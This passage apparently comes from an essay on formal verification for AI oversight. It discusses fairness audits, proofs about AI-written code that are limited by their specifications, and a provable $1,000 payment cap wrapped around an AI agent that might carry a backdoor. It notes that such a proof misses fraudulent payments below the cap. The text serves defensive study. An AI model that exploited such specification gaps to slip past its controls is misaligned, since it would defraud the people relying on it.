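Some useful properties can be stated exactly. For example, an auditor with access to a lender's model can verify that its approval rates for men and women differ by at most five percentage points on a fixed list of applicants. The theorems on fairness audits show that black-box queries reveal very little about how a flexible model behaves outside such a list.

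Code written by AI is probably the most promising case for formal proof, since programmers can often state what code should do. In the refund task from *Looks Fine to Me*, a formal requirement that the total equal charges minus refunds would have exposed the defect without anyone thinking of the right test. But Butler and Finelli note that software is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification, so a proof would not reveal a failure in a case the specification leaves open. Many of the faulty programs in Dong's experiment had specifications that left some cases open.

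Developers can also prove properties of the ordinary software around a model. Suppose an AI agent can pay suppliers only through a small program that refuses any payment above $1,000. A programmer could prove that the limit holds for every possible request without knowing how the agent works or whether it has a backdoor. The proof would not show whether a $900 payment was fraudulent.
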